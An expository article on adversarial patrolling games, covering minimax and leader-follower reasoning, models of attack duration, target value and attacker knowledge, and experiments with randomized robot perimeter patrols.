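# Adversarial patrolling games: moving a guard so that the worst possible attack does the least damage

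## What an adversarial patrolling game is

An adversarial patrolling game is a mathematical model of a guard with more places to protect than she can watch at once. One player, the patroller, moves among the places. The other, the attacker, chooses where and when to strike to do the most damage. The patroller tries to move in a way that keeps the damage low even against the most damaging attack. Alpern, Morton and Papadaki (2011), in *Patrolling games*, give museum guards, airport police and inspectors in a container yard as examples of patrollers.

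Adversarial patrolling is part of game theory, which studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide. *Memory Assignment for Finite-Memory Strategies in Adversarial Patrolling Games* (Kůr, Musil and Řehák, 2025) calls patrolling without an opponent "regular patrolling." The guard wants to discover incidents quickly, so she keeps the gaps between visits short, typically by repeating one tour of all the places. This may work poorly against an attacker who has studied the tour.

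The site is a graph, a set of points (nodes) with lines (edges) between some of them. Each node is a place, such as a room or an airport terminal, and an edge joins two places if the patroller can get from one to the other in a single move. Some or all of the nodes are targets, which the attacker can hit. Time is divided into periods. The patroller is at one node in each period, and for the next she either stays or crosses an edge. The attacker picks a target and a starting period, and must then stay there for a fixed number of periods, the attack duration, while he picks a lock or plants a device. He wins unless the patroller visits the target during that time and stops him.

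In the simplest version, all targets are worth the same, and the patroller's score is the interception probability, which is the chance that she visits the attacked target before the attack is complete. If each target is worth 1, the expected damage is 1 minus this probability. Other versions give targets different values or let damage grow with time. The score is calculated on the assumption that an attack will happen. Attacks are rare, but Alpern and colleagues remark that there would be little point in patrolling without that assumption.

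### Two rooms and one guard

A guard might patrol two rooms, A and B, with a door between them. She is in one room in each period, and an attack takes exactly one period, so she stops an attack only if she is in the attacked room during that period.

Suppose she tosses a coin at the start of her shift to decide where to begin, then changes rooms every period, so that her shift runs ABAB… or BABA…. An attacker who knows this habit but cannot see her gains nothing from it. Whatever room and period he picks, only one of the two sequences puts her there, and he cannot tell which one she is following, so she stops half of his attacks.

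If the attacker can watch the guard through a window, she stops none of his attacks. When he sees her in room A, he knows she will be in B next, so he attacks A in the next period, just after she has left. Her coin toss helped only while he did not know the result, and he can now work it out from where she is.

The guard can do better by tossing a coin before every period and going to A on heads and B on tails, wherever she is. She still stops half of the attacks by the attacker without a window. The attacker with a window sees her in A but learns nothing about where she will be in the next period, so she stops half of his attacks too.

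No patrol can do better than that, because the attacker can also pick his room by a coin toss. The guard is then in the right room half the time, however she moves.

If the guard starts in a random room, the three obvious patrols differ only in *s*, the probability that she stays where she is from one period to the next. Alternating means *s* = 0, flipping a fresh coin each period means *s* = 1/2, and sitting in one room for the whole shift means *s* = 1. If an attacker sees her in A and strikes in the next period, she stops him with probability *s* in A and 1 − *s* in B. He picks the room with the lower probability, so she intercepts him with probability min(*s*, 1 − *s*), which is highest at *s* = 1/2.

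More randomness is not always better. If an attack takes two periods, a guard who alternates between the two rooms stops every attack, even if the attacker can watch her, because she is in each room once in any two successive periods. A guard who tosses a coin to choose her room misses one attack in four, when both tosses send her to the wrong room.

| Patrol | One-period attack, guard unseen | One-period attack, guard seen | Two-period attack, guard seen |
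|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate from a random start | 1/2 | 0 | 1 |
| Sit in a randomly chosen room | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a fresh coin each period | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 |

In the one-period cases, the attacker sees where the patroller is now, and his target is safe only if she is there at the next step. The timing is the same as in *Infinite Horizon Adversarial Patrolling on Networks* (Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, 2012).

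### Minimax, and why moving first costs nothing

A plan that leaves nothing to chance, such as ABAB…, is a pure strategy. A mixed strategy is a set of probabilities over pure strategies. The coin-tossing guard plays one in which every sequence of rooms is equally likely. A best response is a player's best choice against a given strategy of the other side, such as striking the room that an alternating guard is about to leave. A game is zero-sum if whatever one player gains the other loses. Patrolling with a win-or-lose payoff is zero-sum because any increase in the patroller's probability of interception lowers the attacker's chance of success by the same amount.

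In a zero-sum game a cautious patroller can reason as follows. For each mixed strategy she might use, she works out what the attacker's best response would leave her with. She then picks the strategy for which that worst case is best. If P(σ, a) is the interception probability when she uses the mixed strategy σ and he makes the attack a, she computes

max over σ of ( min over a of P(σ, a) ).

The attacker can likewise look for the random choice of attack that most limits the guard's expected payoff. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that in a finite game the two calculations give the same number, called the value of the game. This result is the minimax theorem. In the two-room game with one-period attacks, the value is 1/2, because the guard can guarantee an expected payoff of at least 1/2 by tossing a coin, and the attacker can keep it from exceeding 1/2 by tossing his own.

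Most work on patrolling assumes that the patroller moves first, because a patrol goes on for months and an attacker may watch it before he acts. The patroller commits to a random plan at the outset, and the attacker responds with full knowledge of its probabilities. Games with this order of play are called Stackelberg or leader-follower games.

In a zero-sum game, a minimax patroller loses nothing by announcing her plan, because she has already assumed that the attacker will respond as well as anyone could. She also loses nothing by going first, since a competent attacker would have held her to the same value if both sides had chosen at the same moment. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, sets out the argument for zero-sum games in general, and Vorobeychik and colleagues rely on the same equivalence for patrols on a graph.

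The attacker must learn only the probabilities, not the outcome of the random choice. Conitzer stresses that committing to a mixed strategy differs from choosing a pure strategy at random and then committing to it, because in the second case the opponent sees the chosen strategy before he moves. The alternating guard behind a window made this mistake by choosing at random between two fixed plans when the attacker could see which one she had chosen.

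When the players' interests are not exactly opposed, moving first can help. In Conitzer's example, the leader has two actions, and the first always pays her 1 more than the second, whatever the follower does. If both move at once, she plays the first, the follower plays his best reply to it, and she gets 1. If she commits to the second action, the follower switches to a reply that suits her better, and she gets 2. If she commits to a mix with just over half the weight on the second action, he still switches, and she gets almost 2.5. Von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, proved that a leader's equilibrium payoffs are in general at least as high as those from simultaneous play.

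Real attackers may care about things that matter little to the defender, such as a target's propaganda value or what the attack costs them. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2014) gives an example with three targets and one guard post. The attacker values the targets equally, but the defender's payoffs differ. Covering each target a third of the time minimizes the attacker's best result, but the defender maximizes her own worst result by covering them with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11. In a zero-sum game, the same strategy achieves both aims. The zero-sum assumption is therefore a simplification, but it can also be read as a caution, since the patroller prepares for an opponent who wants exactly what would hurt her most.

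### Guards who do not move, and opponents who run

Korzhyk and colleagues analyse a static security game. The defender assigns resources such as checkpoints or dog teams to targets, and the attacker picks one target. The only thing that matters about the defender's plan is the probability that each target is covered. If she covers targets 1 and 2 half the time and targets 2 and 3 the other half, the coverage probabilities are 1/2, 1 and 1/2. Models like this led to the game-theoretic schedules used in practice, beginning with checkpoints at Los Angeles airport.

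Coverage probabilities alone do not determine how well a patrol works. All three patrols in the table cover each of the two rooms half the time, so a static model does not distinguish between them. Yet against a one-period attacker with a window, two of them stop none of his attacks and the third stops half. Vorobeychik and colleagues make the same point about coast guard ships, which anyone on shore can see. Basilico, Gatti and Amigoni (2012), in *Patrolling security games*, add that the attacker can wait outside for as long as he likes, watching the patrol until he sees a good moment to attack. A model in which each side decides only once cannot represent this waiting.

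In pursuit games, unlike patrolling games, the opponent tries to escape. In the cat-and-mouse problem, for example, both animals move about a graph and the cat tries to land on the mouse. Basilico and colleagues classify related games by who moves. Both sides move in infiltration games, only the pursuer moves in search games, and only the evader moves in ambush games. Patrolling is closest to search, because the patroller travels while the attacker, once he has begun, stays in place until he finishes or she catches him. Before the attack, however, she has nobody to chase. *Multi-Defender Single-Attacker Perimeter Defense Game on a Cylinder* (2026) uses this to distinguish two kinds of game about guarding a boundary. In patrol games, the defenders have little advance knowledge of when or where the attacker will act, and the other kind is called "perimeter defense".

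### Where the model came from

Basilico and colleagues trace security games back to von Neumann's hide-and-seek game, in which one player hides in a cell of a grid and the other chooses a set of cells to search. Flood (1968), in *The Hide and Seek Game of Von Neumann*, recounts that von Neumann found the hider's optimal strategies by turning the game into an assignment problem, the kind that matches workers to jobs. In later search games, the seeker travels through a network and tries to find the hider as quickly as possible. Alpern and colleagues drew on these games but let the attacker appear at any time and gave the patroller a limited window to find him, so the outcome is a win or a loss rather than a search time.

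A second line of research began with police patrols. Chelst (1976), in *Basics of Search Theory Applied to Police Patrol*, derived formulas for the probability that a patrol intercepts a crime in progress. *An Algorithm for Deploying a Crime Directed (Tactical) Patrol Force*, from 1978, divides patrol units among high-crime regions to maximise the weighted chance of interception. Mellor, Glazebrook and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Patrol in a Dispersed Environment*, describe the literature to which both works belong as taking the crime rate of each place as known. That assumption is often reasonable for ordinary crime over a few weeks. But a terrorist or a careful thief can observe where the patrols go and choose another target, which makes past crime figures a poor guide.

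Robotics supplied the mobile guard facing an informed opponent. Agmon, Kraus and Kaminka (2008), in *Multi-Robot Perimeter Patrol in Adversarial Settings*, start from a circular fence 100 metres long with four robots moving at one metre per second. Spaced evenly and all going the same way, the robots pass every point once in 25 seconds, and no arrangement gives more frequent visits everywhere. But an intruder who needs 20 seconds can step in just behind a robot and be through with five seconds to spare, every time. Agmon and her co-authors therefore let the robots turn round at random. At each step the team keeps going with probability *p* and reverses with probability 1 − *p*, all robots together, and an efficient algorithm finds the *p* that gives the weakest stretch of fence the best protection. (Against an intruder who knows nothing and picks his spot blindly, the steady circuit is in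 fact optimal, as Agmon, Sadov and colleagues (2008), in *The Impact of Adversarial Knowledge on Adversarial Planning in Perimeter Patrol*, proved.)

A fence is a very simple graph in which every stretch is worth the same. Between 2008 and 2009, Amigoni, Basilico and Gatti studied a single robot guarding targets of different values, and treated its patrol as a leader-follower game. Agmon, Kaminka and Kraus (2014) note in *Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* that the exact computation takes exponential time for this game, but polynomial time for a perimeter. By 2012, Basilico and colleagues had extended the game to arbitrary graphs, with an attacker who watches the patrol and waits to attack.

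In 2011, Alpern, Morton and Papadaki instead studied an attacker who does not see the patroller, and sought to prove exact values and bounds for one family of graphs at a time. In the "adversarial patrolling game" of Vorobeychik, An and Tambe, from 2012, an attack lasts a single step, and the attacker sees the patroller's current position and values a later success less than an earlier one. A result proved in one of these models need not hold in another, even on the same graph.

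Newer models keep the basic game but change its details. In the model of Mellor and colleagues, the patroller needs time to travel between distant sites and to search each one, and she wants to limit how long an attacker goes undetected. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) replaces the guard with a drone that has to return to a base node to recharge. The attacker sees the drone's position and remembers everywhere it has been, but he cannot see its battery level.

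## Describing the site, the attack and the damage

Computing a patrol requires a numerical description of the site. This is usually a patrolling graph, which attaches numbers to a plain graph of places and moves. *Regstar* (Klaška, Kučera and colleagues, 2021) gives each move a travel time and each target τ an attack duration *d*(τ), a value α(τ), and a probability β(τ) that a visiting patroller notices an attack in progress. Most of these figures are estimates, and an error in one of them can make a perfect patrol useless. From here on, patrols are scored by expected damage, which the patroller wants to keep low.

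### Places, moves and travel times

Lin, Atkinson and colleagues (2013), in *A Graph Patrol Problem with Random Attack Times*, advise at most about 20 locations for a single patroller, because on a much larger graph she has little chance of reaching an attack in time. Dividing the site into large areas keeps the number of locations down, but the model then counts one visit as a check of the whole area. If a visit to the east wing really means a walk down one corridor, the calculated damage is too low. Small areas avoid this error but take more computing time. Basilico and colleagues laid grids over maps of buildings and could find the best location-only patrol for up to 75 cells. To reach 166 cells, they had to simplify the graph, which made the patrol somewhat worse.

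An edge can represent a switch between video feeds instead of a corridor. Lin and colleagues mention a security officer who can watch only one feed at a time but can switch from any feed to any other, so every location is one move from every other.

Locking a door removes an edge from the graph, but a patrol computed in advance may still send the guard through that door. *Time-Constrained Intelligent Adversaries for Automation Vulnerability Testing* (2025) makes this objection to most random patrols, which take a long time to compute and would be invalidated by any change to the environment. Klaška, Musil and colleagues (2022) report in *Minimizing Expected Intrusion Detection Time in Adversarial Patrolling* that their algorithm is fast enough to recompute a patrol when the graph changes, though recomputing helps only if the patroller learns of the change.

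In the simplest models, every move takes one period. Longer trips can be split into one-period steps by adding nodes along the way, but the graph soon becomes very large. For 18 cash machines in Montreal, this method needs more than 3,000 extra nodes, while the best algorithm before *Regstar* could handle about 100 nodes in total. *Regstar* therefore attaches a travel time to each edge. Other delays may matter too. McGrath (2018), in *Optimal Patrol on a Graph Against Random and Strategic Attackers*, counts inspection time separately from travel time, and Basilico and colleagues note that a robot may need a period just to turn around.

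Mellor and colleagues show that the best patrol depends heavily on travel time. In their model, a patroller searching a location finds an attacker there at rate λ, so a full-time search takes 1/λ on average. If travel takes no time, she should divide her effort among all locations at every moment, in proportion to 1/λ. With rates of 1 and 1/2, she gives a third of her effort to the first location and two thirds to the second, and finds an attacker at either one after 3 time units on average. A real guard could only imitate this by switching between locations very quickly, and if travel took any time at all, she would spend the whole shift travelling. She has to stay at each location for a while, and the best route then depends on the layout. On a line, for example, sweeping up and down beats every tour that searches each location once per round.

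### Attack durations and target values

Suppose three targets surround a central hall, each one time unit away from it, as in an example from Kůr and colleagues. A guard who visits the targets in turn returns to each one every 6 units, so she stops every attack if all attacks take 6 units. But suppose an attack on the first target actually takes 4 units, and attacks on the other two take 8. An attacker who watches her leave the first target has 6 units before she returns, so he always succeeds. She could have stopped every attack by going back to the first target after visiting each of the others, which would bring her there every 4 units and to each of the other two every 8.

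Underestimating how long an attack takes is safer than overestimating it. A patroller who reaches a target within 4 units with some probability reaches it within 6 with at least that probability, so the real damage is no worse than she calculated. However, she may overlook a better patrol. If she plans for 4 units at all three targets, no route stops every attack, and she may settle for a random patrol when the simple round would have stopped them all.

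*Regstar* includes an office building with ten offices, where an attack lasting 112 time units is just long enough for a patroller who never overlooks an attack to protect every office with a fixed route. To do so, she must enter each office exactly once per round, with the right timing. In a harder version, attacks last 100 time units and the patroller has a one-in-ten chance of overlooking one. The best patrol the algorithm found for this version protected 52% of the value. Because the patroller can also overlook attacks, the drop is not due to the shorter attacks alone.

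All these durations start when the attacker is already at the target. Basilico and colleagues also give formulas for an intruder who walks in from an entrance. If the patroller can catch him on the way, he is exposed during both the walk and the attack, so a model that leaves out the walk understates how well she protects the site.

How the guard should divide her time depends on the targets' values. Suppose there are two rooms, A worth 1 and B worth 3, and an attack takes one period. If she is in B with probability *q* in each period, regardless of what happened before, an attack on A does an expected damage of *q* and an attack on B does 3(1 − *q*). The worst-case damage is lowest when these are equal, at *q* = 3/4, and is then 3/4. If she treated the rooms as equally valuable, she would spend half her time in each, and an attack on B would do an expected damage of 3/2, twice as much.

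### One shift or an endless patrol

*Optimizing randomized patrols* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2009) describes a game that lasts a fixed time *T*. Kůr and colleagues consider both a patrol of fixed length, which suits a ranger's eight-hour shift, and an endless patrol, which suits a robot or round-the-clock surveillance in successive shifts.

Treating each shift as a separate game can leave a gap where two shifts meet. A guard who alternates between two rooms, A and B, stops every two-period attack during her shift. But if she finishes in A and her replacement starts in A, nobody enters B for two periods, and an attacker who knows the rota can attack B then.

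An endless patrol can be easier to compute than a shift of fixed length, because the number of possible routes through a shift grows exponentially with its length, while a rule that the patroller repeats endlessly can be short. Such a rule assumes that the site stays the same and that the patroller never has to stop, which is unrealistic for the battery-powered drone in *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling*.

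### Three ways of counting the damage

An attack such as picking a lock has a hard deadline: the patroller must arrive before it is complete. The expected damage from such an attack on τ is

α(τ) × P(no visit to τ within *d*(τ)).

The guard who tosses a coin to choose between two rooms misses a quarter of two-period attacks, so if the attacked room is worth 12, the expected damage is 3.

Patrollers also overlook things. If the patroller notices an attack with probability β on each visit, independently of other visits, the probability that she first notices it on visit *k* is (1 − β)^(*k*−1) × β. After *K* visits she has missed it every time with probability (1 − β)^*K*. The expected damage is therefore

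α(τ) × E[(1 − β(τ))^*K*],

where *K* is the number of visits during the attack and E is the average over the patrol's random choices. With β = 0.8, a guard who alternates between two rooms makes one visit during a two-period attack and misses it with probability 0.2. The coin-tossing guard has a 0.4 chance of catching the attacker in each period, so she misses him with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36.

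Independence between looks is a strong assumption. If the attacker has hidden a device well, the third look may fail for the same reason as the first. With β = 0.8, three independent looks miss 0.8% of attacks, while three looks that always fail together miss 20%. *Optimal Patrol to Uncover Threats in Time When Detection Is Imperfect* (Lin, Atkinson and Glazebrook, 2014) lets the detection probability depend on the place, since an unmanned aircraft may find a target more easily in desert than in forest, but it still treats looks as independent.

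Some attacks do more damage the longer they last. Klaška and colleagues give the examples of a fire and a hole in a fuel tank, and Mellor and colleagues add a hidden listening device. There is no deadline in this case. If α(τ) now stands for the damage per unit of time, the expected damage is

α(τ) × E[time until the next visit to τ].

When a guard alternates between two rooms that each lose 1 per period under attack, the worst-case damage is 2, because an attacker who strikes a room just as she leaves has two periods until she returns.

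Klaška and colleagues show that keeping the average gap between visits short is not enough when the patroller moves at random. Suppose she guards two rooms, and each period she stays where she is with probability 0.99 and changes rooms with probability 0.01. Over a long time she spends half her periods in each room, so the average gap between visits to a room is 2. Most of these gaps last one period, while she stays in the room, and a few are very long. An attacker who sees her in one room and strikes the other has 100 periods on average before she arrives.

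The table gives the worst-case damage in all three models when the attacker sees where the guard is now. Each room is worth 1 (or loses 1 per period), and the attacks with a deadline take two periods.

| Patrol | Hard deadline | Deadline, β = 0.8 | Growing damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alternate between the rooms | 0 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Toss a fresh coin each period | 0.25 | 0.36 | 2 |
| Stay with probability 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100 |

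Alternating and coin-tossing patrols are equally good when damage grows with time, but a guard who tosses a coin misses a quarter of the attacks that have a hard deadline. A planner who models a lock-picker's damage as growing with time could therefore choose the wrong patrol.

Randomness can still reduce growing damage when the targets differ. In another example from Klaška and colleagues, the patroller walks between two targets through a middle point, and each move takes one time unit. One target loses 1 per time unit and the other loses 2, and the attacker can see which way she sets off. No fixed route has a worst-case damage below 8. If she picks a target at random each time she reaches the middle, choosing the target that loses 1 with a probability of about 0.3, the worst-case damage falls to about 7.7. If her choice also depends on which target she has just left, she can reduce it to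 6.

### How long the attacker is willing to wait

An attacker who loses nothing by waiting will strike only at the best moment in the whole patrol. Vorobeychik, An and colleagues, in *Computing Solutions in Infinite-Horizon Discounted Adversarial Patrolling Games*, find this implausible. Even a patient attacker would rather strike soon, because waiting gives others more time to catch him, and the defender would rather he struck late. They therefore give each player a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and multiply the player's payoff by γ for every period of delay. If an attack begins at time *t*, lasts *h* periods and succeeds, the attacker's payoff is γ^(*t*+*h*) times the target's value to him. With γ = 0.5, waiting one more period halves this payoff.

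In one example, a Coast Guard boat protects five targets in Newark Bay and New York Harbor from a base that is itself worth nothing. The two most valuable targets are worth 1 each, and an attack takes one period. An infinitely patient attacker waits until the boat goes to one of these two and then attacks the other, so he gets 1 whatever the defender does. A planner who expects such an attacker will therefore rate all patrols equally, including one that never leaves the base. Suppose the attacker's discount factor is really 0.5. He still gets 1 by attacking immediately if the boat stays at the base, but if the defender covers each of the two targets with probability 1/2, an immediate attack gives him only 1/2 on average. Waiting cannot give him more, because even a certain success one period later is worth only 1/2.

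Vorobeychik and colleagues conclude that planning for infinite patience can be arbitrarily bad, but their example does not show this. They say that larger target values would make the ratio between the two results arbitrarily large. However, if every value is 1,000 times larger, the damages are 1,000 and 500, so the difference grows but the ratio is still 2.

The conclusion is right for other sites, however. Suppose a drone can hover over a single target for ten periods before it has to recharge. An infinitely patient attacker waits for it to leave and takes the target's full value, so a planner who expects him gains nothing by flying the drone. If the attacker has γ = 0.5 instead, hovering for the first ten periods cuts the damage to 1/1,024 of what it would be without the drone.

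Overestimating the attacker's patience at least gives a cautious estimate, because discounting can only reduce what the attacker gains. Underestimating it is more dangerous, because the hovering drone offers no protection against someone willing to wait until the eleventh period to strike.

### Different payoffs, and attackers who stay away

The game is no longer zero-sum if the two sides value the targets differently, or if one side has costs that the other does not share. In the model of Vorobeychik and colleagues, for instance, the defender pays for each move, and a helicopter flight may cost more than a boat trip.

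Different discount factors have the same effect, and the defender can exploit them. In one example, two targets are worth 1 each and a third location is a worthless dead end. The defender's discount factor is 0.1 and the attacker's is 0.9. She guards the two targets at random for two rounds, then moves to the dead end and stays there. An immediate attack is worth 0.5 to the attacker, so he prefers to wait for a certain success, which is worth 0.9² = 0.81 to him now. With her discount factor, the defender loses only 0.1² = 0.01. The plan depends on her caring very little about the future, and few owners of a real site would accept it.

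Basilico and colleagues give each target one value for the defender and another for the attacker, and distinguish three outcomes.

| Outcome | Defender's payoff | Attacker's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| She catches him | value of all targets | −ε, a penalty |
| He succeeds at target *t* | value of all targets except *t* | his value for *t* |
| He never attacks | value of all targets | 0 |

The defender gets no bonus for a capture, because with one she might want to be attacked. If a target is worth 10 to her, she catches 80% of attackers and she gains 4 from each capture, then on average she loses 2 from an attack and gains 3.2. Basilico and colleagues reject this as unreasonable for someone whose main purpose is to protect the targets.

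The attacker stays away if no attack is worth the risk. If the patroller catches him with probability *P* and he values the target at *v*, an attack gives him (1 − *P*)*v* − *P*ε on average. This is zero or less when

*P* ≥ *v* / (*v* + ε).

A capture probability of 1/4 is enough to deter the attacker from a target he values at 10 if the penalty for capture is 30. The patroller can then protect the target completely, even though she would stop only a quarter of attacks on it. To deter him from attacking at all, she needs a high enough capture probability at every target and at every moment he might choose. Basilico and colleagues first check whether any patrol achieves this. If none does, they take each possible attack in turn and find the patrol that is best for the patroller among those that make that attack the attacker's best choice. They then keep the best of these patrols.

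When both sides agree on the value of each target, one shortcut is to leave out the attacker's option of staying away, compute the patrol with the lowest worst-case damage, and then check whether it deters him. This can miss a patrol that would have deterred him, because spreading the expected damage evenly is a different aim from making every attack unprofitable.

Deterrence also depends on guesses about the attacker's motives. If the attacker in the example really values the target at 30, a capture probability of 1/4 leaves him with an expected gain of 15, and he attacks. If he faces no penalty and no costs, only a patrol that stops every attack removes his reason to try. *Adversarial patrolling with spatially uncertain alarm signals* (2015) uses simpler payoffs that always add up to 1, and mentions costs for the attacker's actions as a possible extension.

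### Attacks of uncertain length

Lin and colleagues let the attack duration at each location be random, with probabilities that both sides know. The expected damage is then the target's value times the chance that the attack ends before the patroller arrives. Using only the average duration can underestimate this damage. Suppose an attack on one of two rooms takes one period or three with equal probability, so the average is two. A guard who alternates between the rooms would stop every two-period attack, but an attacker who strikes as she leaves a room succeeds whenever he needs only one period, which is half the time.

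The attacker may also choose how long to stay, like a thief who can leave with whatever he has gathered so far. *Patrol Scheduling Against Adversaries with Varying Attack Durations* (Yang, Tsai and colleagues, 2019) introduced a game of this kind, and *Patrol Security Game* (Yang, Weng and colleagues, 2024) extended it. The attacker collects some amount in each period and incurs a penalty *M* if the patroller finds him. With no penalty and a constant amount per period, he has no reason to leave, so he stays until the patroller arrives. His expected gain is then the amount per period times the expected time until her visit, as in the growing-damage model.

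A large penalty makes unpredictability valuable. Suppose the attacker collects 1 per period in a room and can see where the guard is. With *M* = 0, his expected gain is 2 whether she alternates between rooms or tosses a coin to choose one. With *M* = 4, he can still safely gain 1 against an alternating guard by entering a room as she leaves it and staying for one period. Against a coin-tossing guard, he collects 1 each period but has a one-in-two chance of losing 4, so he loses 1 on average and does better to stay away. Yang and colleagues treat their game as zero-sum, so the penalty counts as a gain for the defender. This capture bonus, which Basilico and colleagues avoid, could make a patrol look better than it is to an owner who gains nothing from an arrest.

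If nobody knows even the probabilities, the defender can plan for the shortest attack she thinks possible, though this may rule out patrols that would work well against slower attackers.

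## Deciding what the attacker can see

The best patrol also depends on what the attacker knows about the patroller. Researchers have modeled attackers ranging from a stranger who attacks blindly to an insider who has a copy of her route. Unless a game defines its own payoffs, the scores in this section are the probability that the patroller intercepts the attack, so higher scores are better for her.

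### Five levels of knowledge

The least informed attacker strikes at a random place and time. A vandal who does not know the site has a guard comes close to this.

A better informed attacker knows the probabilities behind the patrol but never sees the patroller. He might be a former employee who remembers how the guards choose their rounds but is now outside a windowless building. Vorobeychik and colleagues wrote in 2012 that the game models behind all security systems then in use assumed an attacker like this. Bošanský, Lisý and colleagues (2011), in *Computing Time-Dependent Policies for Patrolling Games with Mobile Targets*, define a "security game" by this assumption and reserve "patrolling game" for models in which the attacker also sees where the patroller is. By that definition, the game of Alpern and colleagues would not be a patrolling game, because its attacker never sees the patroller,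 so a game's name does not reliably indicate what its attacker can see.

Some attackers, like a thief hiding in one gallery of a museum, see the patroller only when she is at their target. *The Uniformed Patroller Game* (2019) analyses this case.

A fully informed observer knows the patroller's random plan and sees every move as she makes it. Anyone on shore can watch a coast guard boat this way, and an attacker who has broken into the camera system can watch a guard indoors. The result also depends on exactly when the attacker learns of each move. In *Regstar*, Klaška and colleagues assume that he knows the patroller's next destination as soon as she sets off. If a guard tosses a coin each period to choose between two rooms, and he can see which one she is heading for, he attacks the other, and she stops none of his one-period attacks. If an attack takes two periods, she tosses again before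 it ends and stops half of them. She would stop three quarters of these longer attacks if he could see only where she is now.

The best-informed attacker knows the patroller's whole future route. He may have stolen next week's rota, including any random choices made in advance. Randomness gives no protection against him, because he can look for a gap between visits long enough for his attack. A patroller can avoid this danger by making each random choice at the last moment, so that there is no finished route to steal.

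Chiarelli, Dorbec and colleagues (2026), in *Patrolling cop vs omniscient robber*, study how close a cop must come to catch a robber who knows the cop's complete route in advance. The cop follows a fixed walk on a graph, while the robber moves about and tries to avoid capture forever. In a single corridor the capture distance can be zero, because the cop can sweep from one end to the other. Where three long corridors meet, the robber can slip into one that the cop will not search next. For any graph without loops, the exact distance required is half the length of the third-longest branch at a junction, rounded down, using the junction where that branch is longest. Three corridors of four steps each therefore require a distance of two steps. Unlike the attacker in a patrolling game, this robber never has to stay in one place to complete an attack.

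### One fence, five kinds of intruder

The perimeter patrol of Agmon and colleagues shows how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. In one example, 12 segments of fence lie between one robot and the next. Each robot moves one segment per time step, and an intruder needs 11 steps to get through.

If the robots never turn around, each one checks 11 of the 12 segments ahead of it in 11 steps. The robots always detect an intruder in those 11 segments but never one in the last, so the detection probability averages 11/12, or 0.917, with a minimum of 0. When Agmon and colleagues let the robots turn at random, with the probability that best protects the weakest segment, the minimum rises to 0.43 and the average falls to 0.575.

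Their figures cover a random intruder and a fully informed observer, and the results for the other levels follow from the same model.

| What the intruder knows | Never turning | Turning at random |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.917 | 0.575 |
| The random plan, but not where the robots are | 0.917 | 0.575 |
| The plan, and when a robot passes his own segment | 0 | 0.43 to 0.575 |
| The plan and every move so far | 0 | 0.43 |
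| Every future move | 0 | 0 |

An intruder who cannot see the robots gains nothing from knowing that they never turn, because the gap is equally likely to be anywhere. If he can see his own segment, he can wait for a robot to pass and step in behind it. Robots that turn at random are much harder to exploit. They keep going with a probability of 0.82 at each step, so the chance at any moment that they will go straight for the next 11 steps is 0.82^11, or about 11%. Only an intruder who knows their future moves can wait for such a run and be sure of getting through.

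Suppose a fraction *f* of intruders are fully informed observers and the rest choose at random. The two patrols stop equally many when

(1 − *f*) × 0.917 = *f* × 0.43 + (1 − *f*) × 0.575,

which gives *f* ≈ 0.44. If fewer than about 44% of intruders are fully informed, the robots stop more of them by never turning.

Never turning is best against a random intruder because the robots then check as many different segments as possible. The chance of detecting him is the average number of different segments the robots check during his attempt, divided by the total number of segments. A robot that goes straight checks one new segment per step, which is the most it can check. A turn takes at least one step, and afterwards the robot goes back over segments it has just checked. If a robot turns after five steps of an 11-step attempt, it spends the sixth step turning and the last five going back, so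 it checks only five of the 12 segments instead of 11. Spacing the robots evenly also helps, because a robot adds nothing by checking a segment that another has already checked.

### Sixty-eight students try to break in

Agmon and colleagues built a computer game to see how people choose where to break in. Four simulated robots circle a pot of treasure, and the player clicks on the segment where he wants to enter. Sixty-eight senior computer science undergraduates played the game online as part of a course. They knew how far apart the robots were and how long a break-in took, and they learned more about the patrol at each of three stages.

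| Stage | What the player saw | Most successful patrol |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A still picture of the robots | Never turning |
| 2 | Five seconds of movement, with no feedback on his choice | Combine, narrowly |
| 3 | Three minutes of movement, with unlimited attempts and their results | The worst-case patrol |

Combine is a compromise that Agmon and colleagues designed for partly informed intruders. It gives every turning probability the score

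*w* × (average detection) + (1 − *w*) × (1 − standard deviation across the segments),

where *w* is a weight between 0 and 1, and chooses the turning probability with the highest score. The aim is to catch many intruders without leaving some segments much weaker than others.

Even the still picture revealed which way the robots were facing. With 12 segments and an 11-step break-in, 28% of the players chose the one segment that robots going straight would miss, compared with the 8% expected from random clicking. Robots that never turned would therefore have caught 72% of these players, rather than the 92% that the theory predicts for random intruders.

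After five seconds of movement, the three patrols caught similar numbers of attackers on average. Agmon and colleagues preferred Combine because its worst results beat the never-turning patrol's worst, and its best results beat the worst-case patrol's best.

In the third stage, the worst-case patrol clearly beat Combine. Agmon and colleagues did not run the never-turning patrol separately, partly because they thought it would bore the players. In two of the six settings, however, the robots also never turned under Combine. Detection in these settings was 30% or more over the full three minutes, but only 20% when the first 30 seconds were excluded. The same patrol would catch more than 90% of random intruders.

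This result also shows a weakness in Combine. With 12 segments, an 11-step break-in and equal weights, a patrol that never turns scores 0.82. The worst-case patrol's average is so low that it could score at most 0.79, even if it protected every segment equally. A single bad segment in 12 has little effect on the standard deviation, so Combine leaves one segment completely unprotected, and an intruder who has found that segment will always use it.

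The students risked nothing by failing and saw the whole perimeter from above. In the third stage they could also practise as often as they liked, which a real intruder cannot do. That stage gave them extra time as well as feedback, so the experiment does not show which of these helped. A professional, though, might watch for days instead of minutes. The finding that steady patrols become easy to beat once people have watched them is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

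### Attackers who watch for a limited time

Watching a site delays the attack and may get the attacker caught. *Security Games with Limited Surveillance* (An, Kempe and colleagues) therefore allows him only a fixed number of observations. In the paper's airport example, he drives around the entrances on 20 days to see where the police have put checkpoints, and attacks a week later. He starts with a belief about how the police randomize the checkpoints, updates it after each observation, and attacks the target that then looks best. The guards in this model take a new set of positions each day rather than patrolling.

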